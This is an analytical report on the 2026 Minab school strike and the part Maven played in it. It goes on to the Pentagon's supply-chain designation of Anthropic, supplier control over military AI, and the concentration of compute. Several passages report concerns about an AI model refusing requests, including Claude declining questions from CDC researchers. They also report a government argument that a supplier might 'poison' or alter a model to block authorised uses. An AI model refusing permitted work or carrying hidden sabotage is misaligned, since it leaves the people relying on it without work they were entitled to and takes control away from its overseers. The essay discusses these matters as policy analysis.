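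The school building had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. The rest of the base was still a lawful target. Between 2013 and 2016, the Iranians fenced off the school, took down its watchtowers and opened three public entrances. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. But the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplied the target data, still listed the building as part of the base.

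At least one American analyst noticed the change and in 2019 logged remarks about it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. That database kept the old classification, and officers at US Central Command reportedly used its data to produce coordinates for the strike.

They were working in a hurry because the administration wanted an overwhelming first blow. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In earlier conflicts, staff needed hours to list proposed targets and check that they fitted an operation's aims. With the Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 sources of data, much of that work took several minutes. The school, still classified as a Guard facility, was among the targets recommended for the first day.

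Lawyers and commanders still had to review the list, but they would have been reading the same classification. As Just Security points out, a legal review based on the DIA's data would not have exposed the mistake. Under US doctrine, officers are supposed to confirm a target's current status before this review, using all available intelligence. Natali Gbele, a legal researcher in Munich, explains in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) that officers should consult the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite images, when the DIA's information is out of date. This safeguard works only if someone realises that the information is out of date.

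Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some of Central Command's staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data. They added that users of such tools often come to expect things the contract doesn't promise.

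The expectation had some basis. After the strike, Palantir gave Maven a new function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags problems that reviewers may have missed, and it has reportedly caught some already. Marta Bo argues in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) that platforms of this kind could already flag old data if their users configured them properly. The public evidence doesn't show whether Maven lacked a suitable check in February or had one that nobody was using.

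Another check on strikes was the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, which mapped where civilians lived and worked near a target and suggested less dangerous ways to attack it. The year before the Minab strike, the Pentagon under Hegseth cut these teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's own team went from ten people to one. None of these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were never compulsory. Officials blame the lack of a review on both the cuts and a decision to keep the teams out of planning.

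They can't say whether a review would have caught the error. One person could not have carefully examined 1,000 targets in a few days. Ten people would still have had a lot to examine, at 100 each, but a planner who knew that a specialist would review sites in towns might have sent this one over first.

### What outsiders can confirm

Anyone can check the beginning and end of this account. Satellite images show the wall and the playground, and video and missile fragments point to Tomahawks, which in this war only US forces are known to use. The rest comes from officials who spoke anonymously about an investigation the Pentagon has not published. This includes the 2019 note, the minutes Maven saved and what staff expected of Maven.

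In March, officials described the strike as a human error and thought it unlikely that AI was to blame. By September, officials involved in the investigation were listing over-reliance on Maven among the causes. Both explanations could be right. People failed to correct the record, the software carried their mistake forward, and over-reliance on the software would explain why nobody stopped it. Reporters also asked whether Anthropic's Claude model, which the military had used within Maven, had picked out the school. The Asser Institute considers Claude unlikely to have been the primary cause.

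UN investigators give a different account of the intelligence, finding that the United States had relied on information suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. If that is correct, somebody had considered this location recently, which makes missing a school harder to excuse. If the United States relied only on the old record, perhaps nobody involved in the strike had looked at the building.

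### An investigation that nobody outside has read

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the missiles were American, but President Trump at first blamed Iran. In July he said he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. By then the military had been investigating for four months. *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (Kumar, 2026) describes the inquiry as a fact-finding exercise under Army Regulation 15-6, led by a general from outside the chain of command of those involved. It was meant to establish how the mistake happened and to confirm that the dead were civilians.

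Officials say the investigators' report has been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is continuing. A second review seems to have stalled. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a July CNN report on the delay. *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, gives more detail from CNN's report. According to that account, two phases of damage assessment had confirmed American responsibility within a week, but the Pentagon never authorised the third, which would have looked for the causes. The DIA normally carries out the third phase, so it would have been examining an error in its own data.

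Members of Congress have tried several ways to get answers about the strike. In the spring, more than 120 Democrats asked whether the Pentagon would investigate it as a possible war crime. In June, senators moved to withhold Hegseth's travel money until the Pentagon released its report, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings again in July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026).

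In October, unnamed sources said that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold the report back until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The House and Senate had both put clauses in their drafts of the annual defence bill to force its release. The House clause gives the Pentagon 30 days from the report's completion, so the Pentagon can delay the deadline by saying that the investigation continues. When a reporter asked Hegseth on 20 October what he would tell the families, he said that the investigation was continuing, in a clip posted by Rupar (2026).

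On 10 November the House voted 211 to 204 to send articles of impeachment against Hegseth to a committee, effectively ending the impeachment effort (NPR's *House votes to effectively end the impeachment effort against Pete Hegseth* (2026)). The articles accused Hegseth of dismantling the system for protecting civilians and cited Minab, according to Hindustan Times' *Hegseth Survives Impeachment Effort in House*. But they also covered the legality of the war, the capture of Venezuela's president and strikes on boats, so the vote is weak evidence of what members thought of the school strike.

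Later that month the Pentagon had still given no cause, according to reporting by The Atlantic that the Russian site 72news.ru relayed. Hegseth had also barred the military from supporting congressional visits to the region without his personal approval, and the Pentagon had refused a senator's request to see the Qatar base that houses a Central Command headquarters. The defence bill was still before Congress on 3 December, according to The Washington Sun. As December began, there was no public sign that the United States had punished anyone for the strike or paid any of the families. CBS News' *House blocks Massie's effort to impeach Hegseth, voting to kill resolution* notes that the Democrats take control of both chambers in January. They have promised to investigate Hegseth's Pentagon, and will then be able to subpoena the report instead of asking for it.

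### Whether the strike broke the law

At an urgent UN debate on 27 March, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged the United States to finish its inquiry (The Standard's *UN demands justice after Iran school strike* (2026)). The fullest outside finding came in September from the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts. The panel said it had "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab and at a sports complex in Lamerd, where 22 people died. US Central Command denies the Lamerd strike.

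The mission also urged full compensation for the victims and an independent investigation (Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026). Its findings are not binding, and the White House and State Department rejected them (Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*).

American officials have mostly responded by denying that anyone meant to hit a school. The serious legal criticism rests on the rule on precautions in Additional Protocol I, which includes the duty to verify targets, and hardly any of it depends on intent. The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts the rule as binding customary law. Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) concludes that the attack almost certainly broke the rule, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) reaches the same conclusion.

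The best defence is that commanders have to act on the information they have. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual says that they should be judged by their good faith and that mistakes alone don't prove a failure to take precautions. Which precautions are feasible also depends on the time available, and officers preparing 1,000 strikes had very little for each.

This defence works for the crew that launched the missile, but much less well for the organisation behind them, because the United States chose when to start the war and could have struck this building a day later or not at all. The building was a fixed site, and reporters found the school's website and years of its online activity without secret intelligence. Gbele argues that the duty to verify also covers the software. In this case, staff who relied on Maven to catch old data should first have checked whether it did.

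A breach of the duty to take precautions is not automatically a war crime, and whether the Minab strike was one could depend on whether recklessness is enough. In April more than 100 US-based experts in international law said that the strike could be a war crime if those responsible were reckless. Cox (2021), in *Recklessness Intent and War Crimes*, finds that international tribunals have accepted recklessness only in specific, limited conditions. The US military generally requires the act to have been deliberate.

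Even the wider test requires that someone saw the risk and took it. The UN mission concluded that the United States attacked "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". But a criminal court tries individuals, and several people may each have held only part of the relevant knowledge. The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 did not plan the strike, and the planners may never have seen the note. Whoever cut the civilian-harm teams could have foreseen more mistakes in general, but probably knew nothing about a school in Minab.

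Bo answers that a failure to verify can be so gross that it is itself evidence of recklessness or intent. She thinks it would be difficult to argue that the officers did not at least accept the risk. That inference seems too quick on the present evidence, though it would be much stronger if the planners knew how old the record was or had been told that nobody had checked it. According to Just Security, an old database entry that nobody recognised as wrong falls well short of the intent that the Rome Statute requires.

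The International Criminal Court is unlikely to hear a case over the strike. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to it, so it could act only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto, referred the case. An American court-martial is more realistic. Article 92 of the US military's criminal code punishes dereliction of duty, including negligent dereliction. The prosecution would have to show that a particular person had a duty to check the record, knew or should have known of that duty, and failed to carry it out. The article applies only to uniformed personnel, so it would not cover a civilian analyst, a Palantir employee or the defense secretary.

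State responsibility is the easiest test to meet. American forces fired the missiles, and if they broke the rule on precautions, the United States owes the victims full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation. Obtaining that reparation would be harder. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, and in a 1996 settlement the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting liability. The United States has since withdrawn from a 1955 friendship treaty that was one of Iran's grounds for that case, so a similar claim over Minab would be harder to bring.

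### Kunduz in 2015 and Kabul in 2021

Two earlier American strikes, neither of which investigators blamed on AI, help to show what AI has changed. In October 2015 a gunship crew attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew were looking for a building about 400 metres away that the Taliban had seized. In August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, a drone strike killed ten civilians, including seven children. Operators had followed an aid worker's car for about eight hours and decided that he was preparing a bombing.

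| | Kunduz, 2015 | Kabul, 2021 | Minab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inquiry** | Military investigation led by a general | Review by the Air Force's inspector general | Military investigation led by a general |
| **Disclosure** | Redacted report after seven months | Admission after 19 days, summary of findings after nine weeks | No findings published after nine months |
| **Punishment** | Administrative measures against 16 people, no criminal charges | None | None known |
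| **Payment** | About $6,000 for each death, and $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital | Condolence payments offered, amount not published | None known |

The failure to prosecute anyone predates AI. The military accepted that some of those involved in the Kunduz hospital attack had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war, but it reserved the term "war crimes" for intentional acts. Lawyers argued about recklessness then much as they do now, as Opinio Juris' *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (2016) shows. *“Mistakes” in War* (2024), which opens with Kunduz, includes legal responsibility for recklessness among the possible reforms it discusses. If no one is criminally charged over Minab, that will be normal for an American strike that the military regards as a mistake.

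The payments for Kunduz are not a model of state responsibility either. As Kumar explains, such payments admit no wrongdoing and don't try to meet the international standard for compensation. A family that received $6,000 for a death at Kunduz got far less than the airliner settlement provided, which was about $250,000 for each of the 248 Iranians killed.

The errors also resemble those in earlier strikes. The hospital in Kunduz was on a no-strike list, but the gunship had taken off early without loading it, so the correct information existed but the crew couldn't see it. The same was true of the 2019 note about Minab. In Kabul the operators had hours to watch their target, and the inspector general found that confirmation bias had led them to read innocent behaviour as a threat. More time would not necessarily have helped them. The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is an even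 closer parallel, because planners had located the target with the help of an outdated map. The CIA dismissed one officer over the bombing, and the United States paid China $28 million for the building.

Minab stands out for its secrecy. After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon admitted its mistake within three weeks. It had defended the strike until The New York Times showed that the driver was an aid worker, and the newspaper later had to sue to get a redacted version of an investigation. AI does not explain the longer silence over Minab. Investigators reportedly traced the strike to a wrong label in a database, which any official with access can read, and to ordinary failures to check it. Matthias's responsibility gap does not apply either, because it arises when a machine acts unpredictably, and no such machine was involved.

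The reforms that followed Kabul matter more to this comparison than the lack of punishment. The Biden administration disciplined nobody but built up the civilian-harm teams to make similar mistakes less likely. That choice is defensible because the causes lay mostly in how the military worked. Its weakness is that the next administration could undo the reforms, and did so before Minab.

AI probably contributed to the strike mainly by making haste possible. Without Maven, Central Command would have needed more people or more time to prepare so many targets. But Central Command considered the Guard's navy a high priority, and planners working by hand from the same record might have listed the school too. If the officials are right, misplaced trust in Maven also contributed, though a human assistant with a reputation for thoroughness could have caused the same complacency.

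Scale may be the larger difference. The crews at Kunduz and Kabul each misjudged one target, but a shared database can contain many old entries. If one in 200 were as wrong as the entry for Minab, a day of 1,000 strikes would hit five such places before anybody had investigated the first. Software also adds a supplier that rejects responsibility for checking the data, although officers thought its product was checking it.

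Investigators can still trace the error to a label that a person entered years ago. That would be harder if a model had classified the building from images and movements, and the only record of why was a score.

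## Whether governments or their AI suppliers set the limits on use

Palantir disclaimed responsibility for the data behind the Minab strike, but Anthropic wanted more say over the use of its product. The military had used Anthropic's Claude model within Palantir's software. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon responded with a ban. Two American courts have since ruled differently on the ban.

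### What a supplier still controls after the sale

Unlike the maker of an artillery shell, an AI company keeps some influence over its product after the military takes delivery, mainly because it decides how the model behaves. It trains the model to do some tasks and refuse others, and the buyer can't find every refusal by inspecting the model. Justice Department lawyers argued in court that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it does hardware (Huamani 2026, *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance,’ and that’s illegal*). Each new version may behave differently from the last. The contract can also forbid tasks that the model would perform well.

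Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, describe some less obvious kinds of supplier influence. A supplier can gain bargaining power simply because it might withdraw. It may be the only party that can explain why a model refused a request. Over time, officers may start to plan around what their usual model will and won't do. None of this requires bad intent. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often these things happen.

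How much a supplier controls after delivery depends on who runs the model. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Anthropic's Claude Gov, a model for national security work. The evidence in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) shows that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before approving it. An installed version doesn't change, and Anthropic can't see the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Anthropic therefore had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy, which was purely contractual, and could influence use only through the model's training and the terms of the contract.

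### From a $200 million contract to a ban

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

That autumn the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon insisted on a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

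That same month, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that the military used Claude in the raid. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an Anthropic executive questioned a software vendor about Claude's use in an operation, which media reports filed in court by Anthropic identify as the raid. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, later cited the question as a reason for distrust. The California record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability, the law or morality. Anthropic took no known step to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company didn't object to it.

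On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first treated the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Government lawyers later conceded that his order had no basis in statute. The war with Iran began on 28 February, and the military used Claude in it, according to CNBC reporting relayed in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

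On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Governments had normally used that label for companies linked to foreign adversaries. A memo by Michael, dated 2 March, had called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". On 4 March Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about the draft contract that "we are very close here".

### Why the two courts differed

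Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, which the First Amendment protects even when they concern a contract.

Much of the evidence was about timing. The restrictions had been in place for two years, during which Anthropic received a top-secret security clearance and regular praise. Nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a supply-chain concern before the dispute became public. Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment on social media before officials had written any justification for it. In his later memo explaining the decision, Michael complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

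The government also changed its account of the danger. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updated models, and government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin noted that many technology suppliers could do the same.

The law at issue in California, Section 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin held that a company doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The Pentagon had also failed to explain why milder measures would not work. Its own rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it had used one by Michael, who was negotiating the contract.

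The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. It rested on a 2018 law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to Anthropic's later rehearing petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, a company manipulates a model by training it to refuse tasks. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that its motive didn't matter.

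| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| **Whose conduct the law covers** | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| **Whether the supplier must have a bad motive** | Yes | No |
| **Why the Pentagon acted** | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| **Procedural failures** | Serious enough to help invalidate the designation | Harmless |
| **Result** | The government may not enforce the designation | The designation remains in force |

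The two readings of the statutes are compatible. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) points out that the appeals court did not dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had no bad motive. But the courts disagree about the Pentagon's motive. According to the National Law Review, the D.C. Circuit observed that the Pentagon had tolerated years of advocacy from Anthropic and kept trying to do business with it. That is a good reason to think the contract clause mattered. The clause better explains why the Pentagon stopped using Claude than why Hegseth tried to stop every contractor from dealing with the company at all.

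The D.C. Circuit was also more deferential. According to Steptoe, the court asked only whether the Pentagon's decision was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at a government agency. In Lin's account, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

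That evidence concerns refusals that Anthropic trained into a model, whereas the California record describes Anthropic's two remaining restrictions on the military as contractual. A contract clause can lead to a lawsuit, but it can't stop software during a battle. Katsas answered that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to prevent uses the Pentagon considered authorised (quoted in Associated Press, 2026). The best argument for the majority's reading is that a commander whose software refuses a task has the same problem whatever the reason for the refusal.

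The problem with this reading is that it could cover every major AI company, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. The National Law Review adds that a software firm able to cut off customers who don't pay could also count as a risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, warned that the government could designate any contractor that enforced a restriction it disliked. A supplier that states its limits openly would be easier to designate than one that hides them, which seems a strange result for a law meant partly to prevent sabotage.

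The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld still applies. Contractors must remove Anthropic's products from Pentagon work when a contracting officer tells them to in writing (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

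Congress could settle part of the question. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) describes language in a defence bill that would stop the government from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms.

### The terms that OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. The part OpenAI published lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. It also bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

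Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons applied regardless of Pentagon policy. OpenAI's restriction depends on that policy, which does not specify when a person must make the decision. OpenAI has said that its contract refers to the laws and policies in force at signing, so a later change should not loosen the restriction. Even if that is right, the restriction is no stricter than the policy was at signing.

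OpenAI kept more technical control than Anthropic had. It said it would provide the models only through the cloud, with its own safety filters and security-cleared staff involved. In an internal memo that the press obtained, Amodei dismissed this "safety layer" as "safety theater". But if the filters work, OpenAI could block a request during an operation, which Anthropic can't do with Claude Gov. Blocking a request would presumably also count as manipulation on the D.C. Circuit's reading. The Pentagon's willingness to accept the filters suggests that it objected less to technical limits than to a company setting limits stricter than the law.

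Google has changed its position more than either company. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, it decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies. Google dropped the pledge on weapons in February 2025. In April 2026 it reportedly agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful government purpose on classified networks. Under the reported terms, the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no veto over lawful operations.

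### Starlink in Ukraine

The clearest case of a supplier affecting a particular operation involves satellites rather than AI. Ukraine's armed forces have depended on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, since the first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. SpaceX operates the network continuously and can decide where it works and which terminals connect.

In September 2022 Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with sea drones that needed Starlink. The service did not cover Crimea, and Musk refused an urgent request to extend it. He said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had also ordered coverage cut during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in autumn 2022, but SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

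Musk's fear of escalation may have been reasonable, and governments supporting Ukraine shared it. But a private citizen made the decision, and no US military contract covered the service at the time. The Pentagon signed one in 2023. In February 2026 SpaceX used the same kind of control to help Ukraine. It allowed only registered terminals to connect, which cut off those that Russian troops had obtained.

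Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations, but that term fits Musk's refusal better. SpaceX could affect an attack already under way, while Anthropic had set two general restrictions before the military installed the model. Michael says Anthropic offered to make exceptions if the Pentagon called in real time to ask. If so, the company would have had some say over individual operations, but only those its restrictions would otherwise have ruled out.

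### Public authority and private refusal

The main reason to leave decisions about force to the government is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argues that a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". AFPI filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, where the majority also held that the president and the secretary must balance the risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

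Amodei accepts much of this. He agrees that the military makes operational decisions and says Anthropic's exceptions concern "high-level usage areas", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. A company that declines to sell something also leaves the government free to buy it elsewhere, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers. But that argument is less convincing once the military depends on the product, because finding a replacement takes time.

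The argument for private refusal is strongest where the law does not yet address what the technology can do. An "all lawful use" clause restricts the government only as much as the law does. A government agency can already buy location records and other personal data from brokers, for example, and AI could combine millions of these records into profiles that no staff of analysts could compile. A company that refuses to help gives legislators time to decide whether to allow this. Suppliers' refusal could also matter if a leader tried to use AI in a coup.

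Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was partly technical. Amodei argued that the model would make mistakes, which is closer to an engineering judgment than to an objection to policy. A model's maker may know more than its buyer about how it fails. The Pentagon could test such a claim itself, and would have good reason to heed it if the tests supported it.

However, refusal by companies is an unreliable check. A company may change its mind, as Google did, or a rival may take the contract, as OpenAI did within hours. A refusal has the most effect when the company has no good competitors, but that is also when it is most like a private veto. Companies may also refuse the wrong things, since a chief executive who can withhold AI from an unlawful surveillance programme can also withhold it from a country defending itself against invasion.

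Lin's ruling suggests a reasonable division of responsibility. The Pentagon may choose another supplier, but it may not punish a company for explaining publicly why it refused. A supplier should state its limits before the military relies on its product, and should not add any during an operation. Without protection from punishment, few companies could afford to refuse. Anthropic, one of the richest AI companies in the world, told the court that it stood to lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Trade associations for government contractors said their members feared similar treatment.

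### Keeping models replaceable

The conflict would matter less if the military could easily change suppliers. Wei and Shu propose that armed forces buy AI models as interchangeable parts and own the system around them. They call the aim "decision sovereignty", meaning that the state controls what a model's output may inform, which model handles each task, when versions change, what the system refuses, what it records, and who gives final approval for action.

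Suppose a commercial vision model estimates a 92 per cent probability that a lorry is a rocket launcher. In this design, state-controlled software would convert the estimate into a standard format, compare it with the army's threshold and record which version of the model produced it. The software would then send the case to an officer, who could reject it. The model could not trigger a strike by itself. If the supplier withdrew, the army could connect a different model and keep its threshold, records and approval process.

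In practice the change would take more work than that. Two models may both give a confidence score of 92 per cent even though one is right far more often, so the army would have to test the new model and perhaps choose a new threshold. It would also have to pay to keep a second supplier's model ready. Wei and Shu suggest that procurement officers ask whether the mission can continue if one supplier changes its policy, withdraws its service or fails certification.

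The Pentagon would have struggled to pass that test in early 2026. It gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and used Claude in a war that began the day after Trump ordered agencies to stop using them. It has since had time to switch, and Michael said on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

Having several suppliers protects an army only if they don't all object to the same thing. If two suppliers each had a 10 per cent chance of withdrawing in a given year, and decided independently, the chance of losing both would be 1 per cent. But a scandal over a military operation might lead both to withdraw at once. An army could guard against this by keeping a copy of a model that it had the right to use indefinitely, although the copy would fall behind newer models.

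Replaceable models would also make a supplier's refusal a weaker check on abuse, since a supplier that can't disrupt an operation can't stop an abusive one. A state that adopts this design therefore has a greater need for laws, courts and legislators to set the limits that a company might otherwise have set.

Ownership of the surrounding system also matters. If the US military replaces Claude within the Maven Smart System, it still depends on Palantir for the software that connects the models to its data and users. Poland agreed on 27 November to buy Maven for about $300 million over five years. Its defence minister said the Polish armed forces would keep the servers and data, with "all the keys in our hands". Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* points out that this doesn't settle who updates the software, or what Poland would do if it wanted to leave in the third year. The minister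 also said no European company could offer the same capabilities.

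## Which countries have the inputs that AI weapons need

Poland spends a larger share of its national income on its armed forces than the United States does, yet it still turned to an American company for Maven. Besides money, a state that wants AI-enabled forces needs computing power, capable models, drones and their parts, combat data, and people who can combine them. Whether AI shifts coercive capacity towards a few states depends largely on how scarce each input is and which countries have it.

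### Military spending and how concentrated it is

Economists measure how far a few firms dominate a market by squaring each firm's share and adding up the squares. The same index works for countries' shares of the world's military spending. It would be 1 if one country did all the spending and 0.1 (10 × 0.1²) if ten countries each did a tenth. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal spenders that would produce the same index value.

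SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks military budgets, lists the 40 largest spenders, which account for 94 per cent of the world's $2,887 billion in 2025. The other countries are so small that their squared shares hardly affect the index. SIPRI also gives each country's real change in spending since 2016 and since 2024, which makes it possible to work out the index for those years:

| Year | US share of world spending | Index | Equivalent number of equal spenders |
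|---|---|---|---|
| **2016** | 42% | 0.20 | 5.1 |
| **2024** | 37% | 0.16 | 6.3 |
| **2025** | 33% | 0.14 | 7.4 |

These figures value every year's spending at 2025 prices and exchange rates. At 2016 exchange rates, the US share in 2016 was probably nearer 39 per cent, so the index would still have fallen, but by less. Much of the drop in the last year reflects SIPRI's practice of counting military aid as spending by the donor. American spending fell in 2025 mainly because Congress approved no new military aid for Ukraine.

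Military spending therefore became less concentrated while armed forces were bringing AI into targeting. But spending is a poor measure of AI-enabled force. In 2025 the United States allocated $23.8 billion to two classes of submarine, about 16 times the value Severini gives for the whole Maven programme. A dollar also buys far more drones in Ukraine than in the United States. Some budgets are mostly secret, and SIPRI estimates that Russia classified about 79 per cent of its national defence budget in 2025.

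The largest omission from military spending data is civilian investment. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five American technology companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, compared with $102 billion for China's main technology companies. The American figure is four-fifths of the US military budget.

### Computing power and advanced chips

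Computing power is much more concentrated than military spending. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used public data on more than 500 systems and found that in April 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of their total performance and China 15 per cent. These two shares give an index of 0.585 (0.75² + 0.15²), and the rest of the world can add at most 0.01. The index is about four times the one for military spending, and is what 1.7 countries with equal shares would produce. The dataset could miss secret systems, including military ones.

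Analysts usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. In January 2026 the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, put China's total at about 2.8 million in April. China's share was less than 19 per cent, because the world total had grown since January.

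By October, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated the figure at 4.6 million, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. This estimate includes chips that Chinese companies smuggle in or rent abroad. The two estimates come from different models, so the difference between them does not reliably measure growth.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to a finding of 6 November 2026 summarised in *AI data centers*, by the research group Epoch AI. Horinger has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100 chips and cost about $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The 7 per cent ratio implies that Colossus 2 has the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100 chips.

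Huawei doesn't publish these numbers. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains that Epoch AI counted and measured the cooling equipment in satellite images, estimated how much heat it could remove, and used that to work out the site's electrical power. It then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. The site's substation and backup generators provided a rough check.

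The comparison exaggerates the gap between the two countries, because Horinger holds less than 2 per cent of the 4.6 million H100-equivalents that the Institute for Progress attributes to China. The 7 per cent figure does show how far China lags in building very large single sites, which matter most for training the strongest models.

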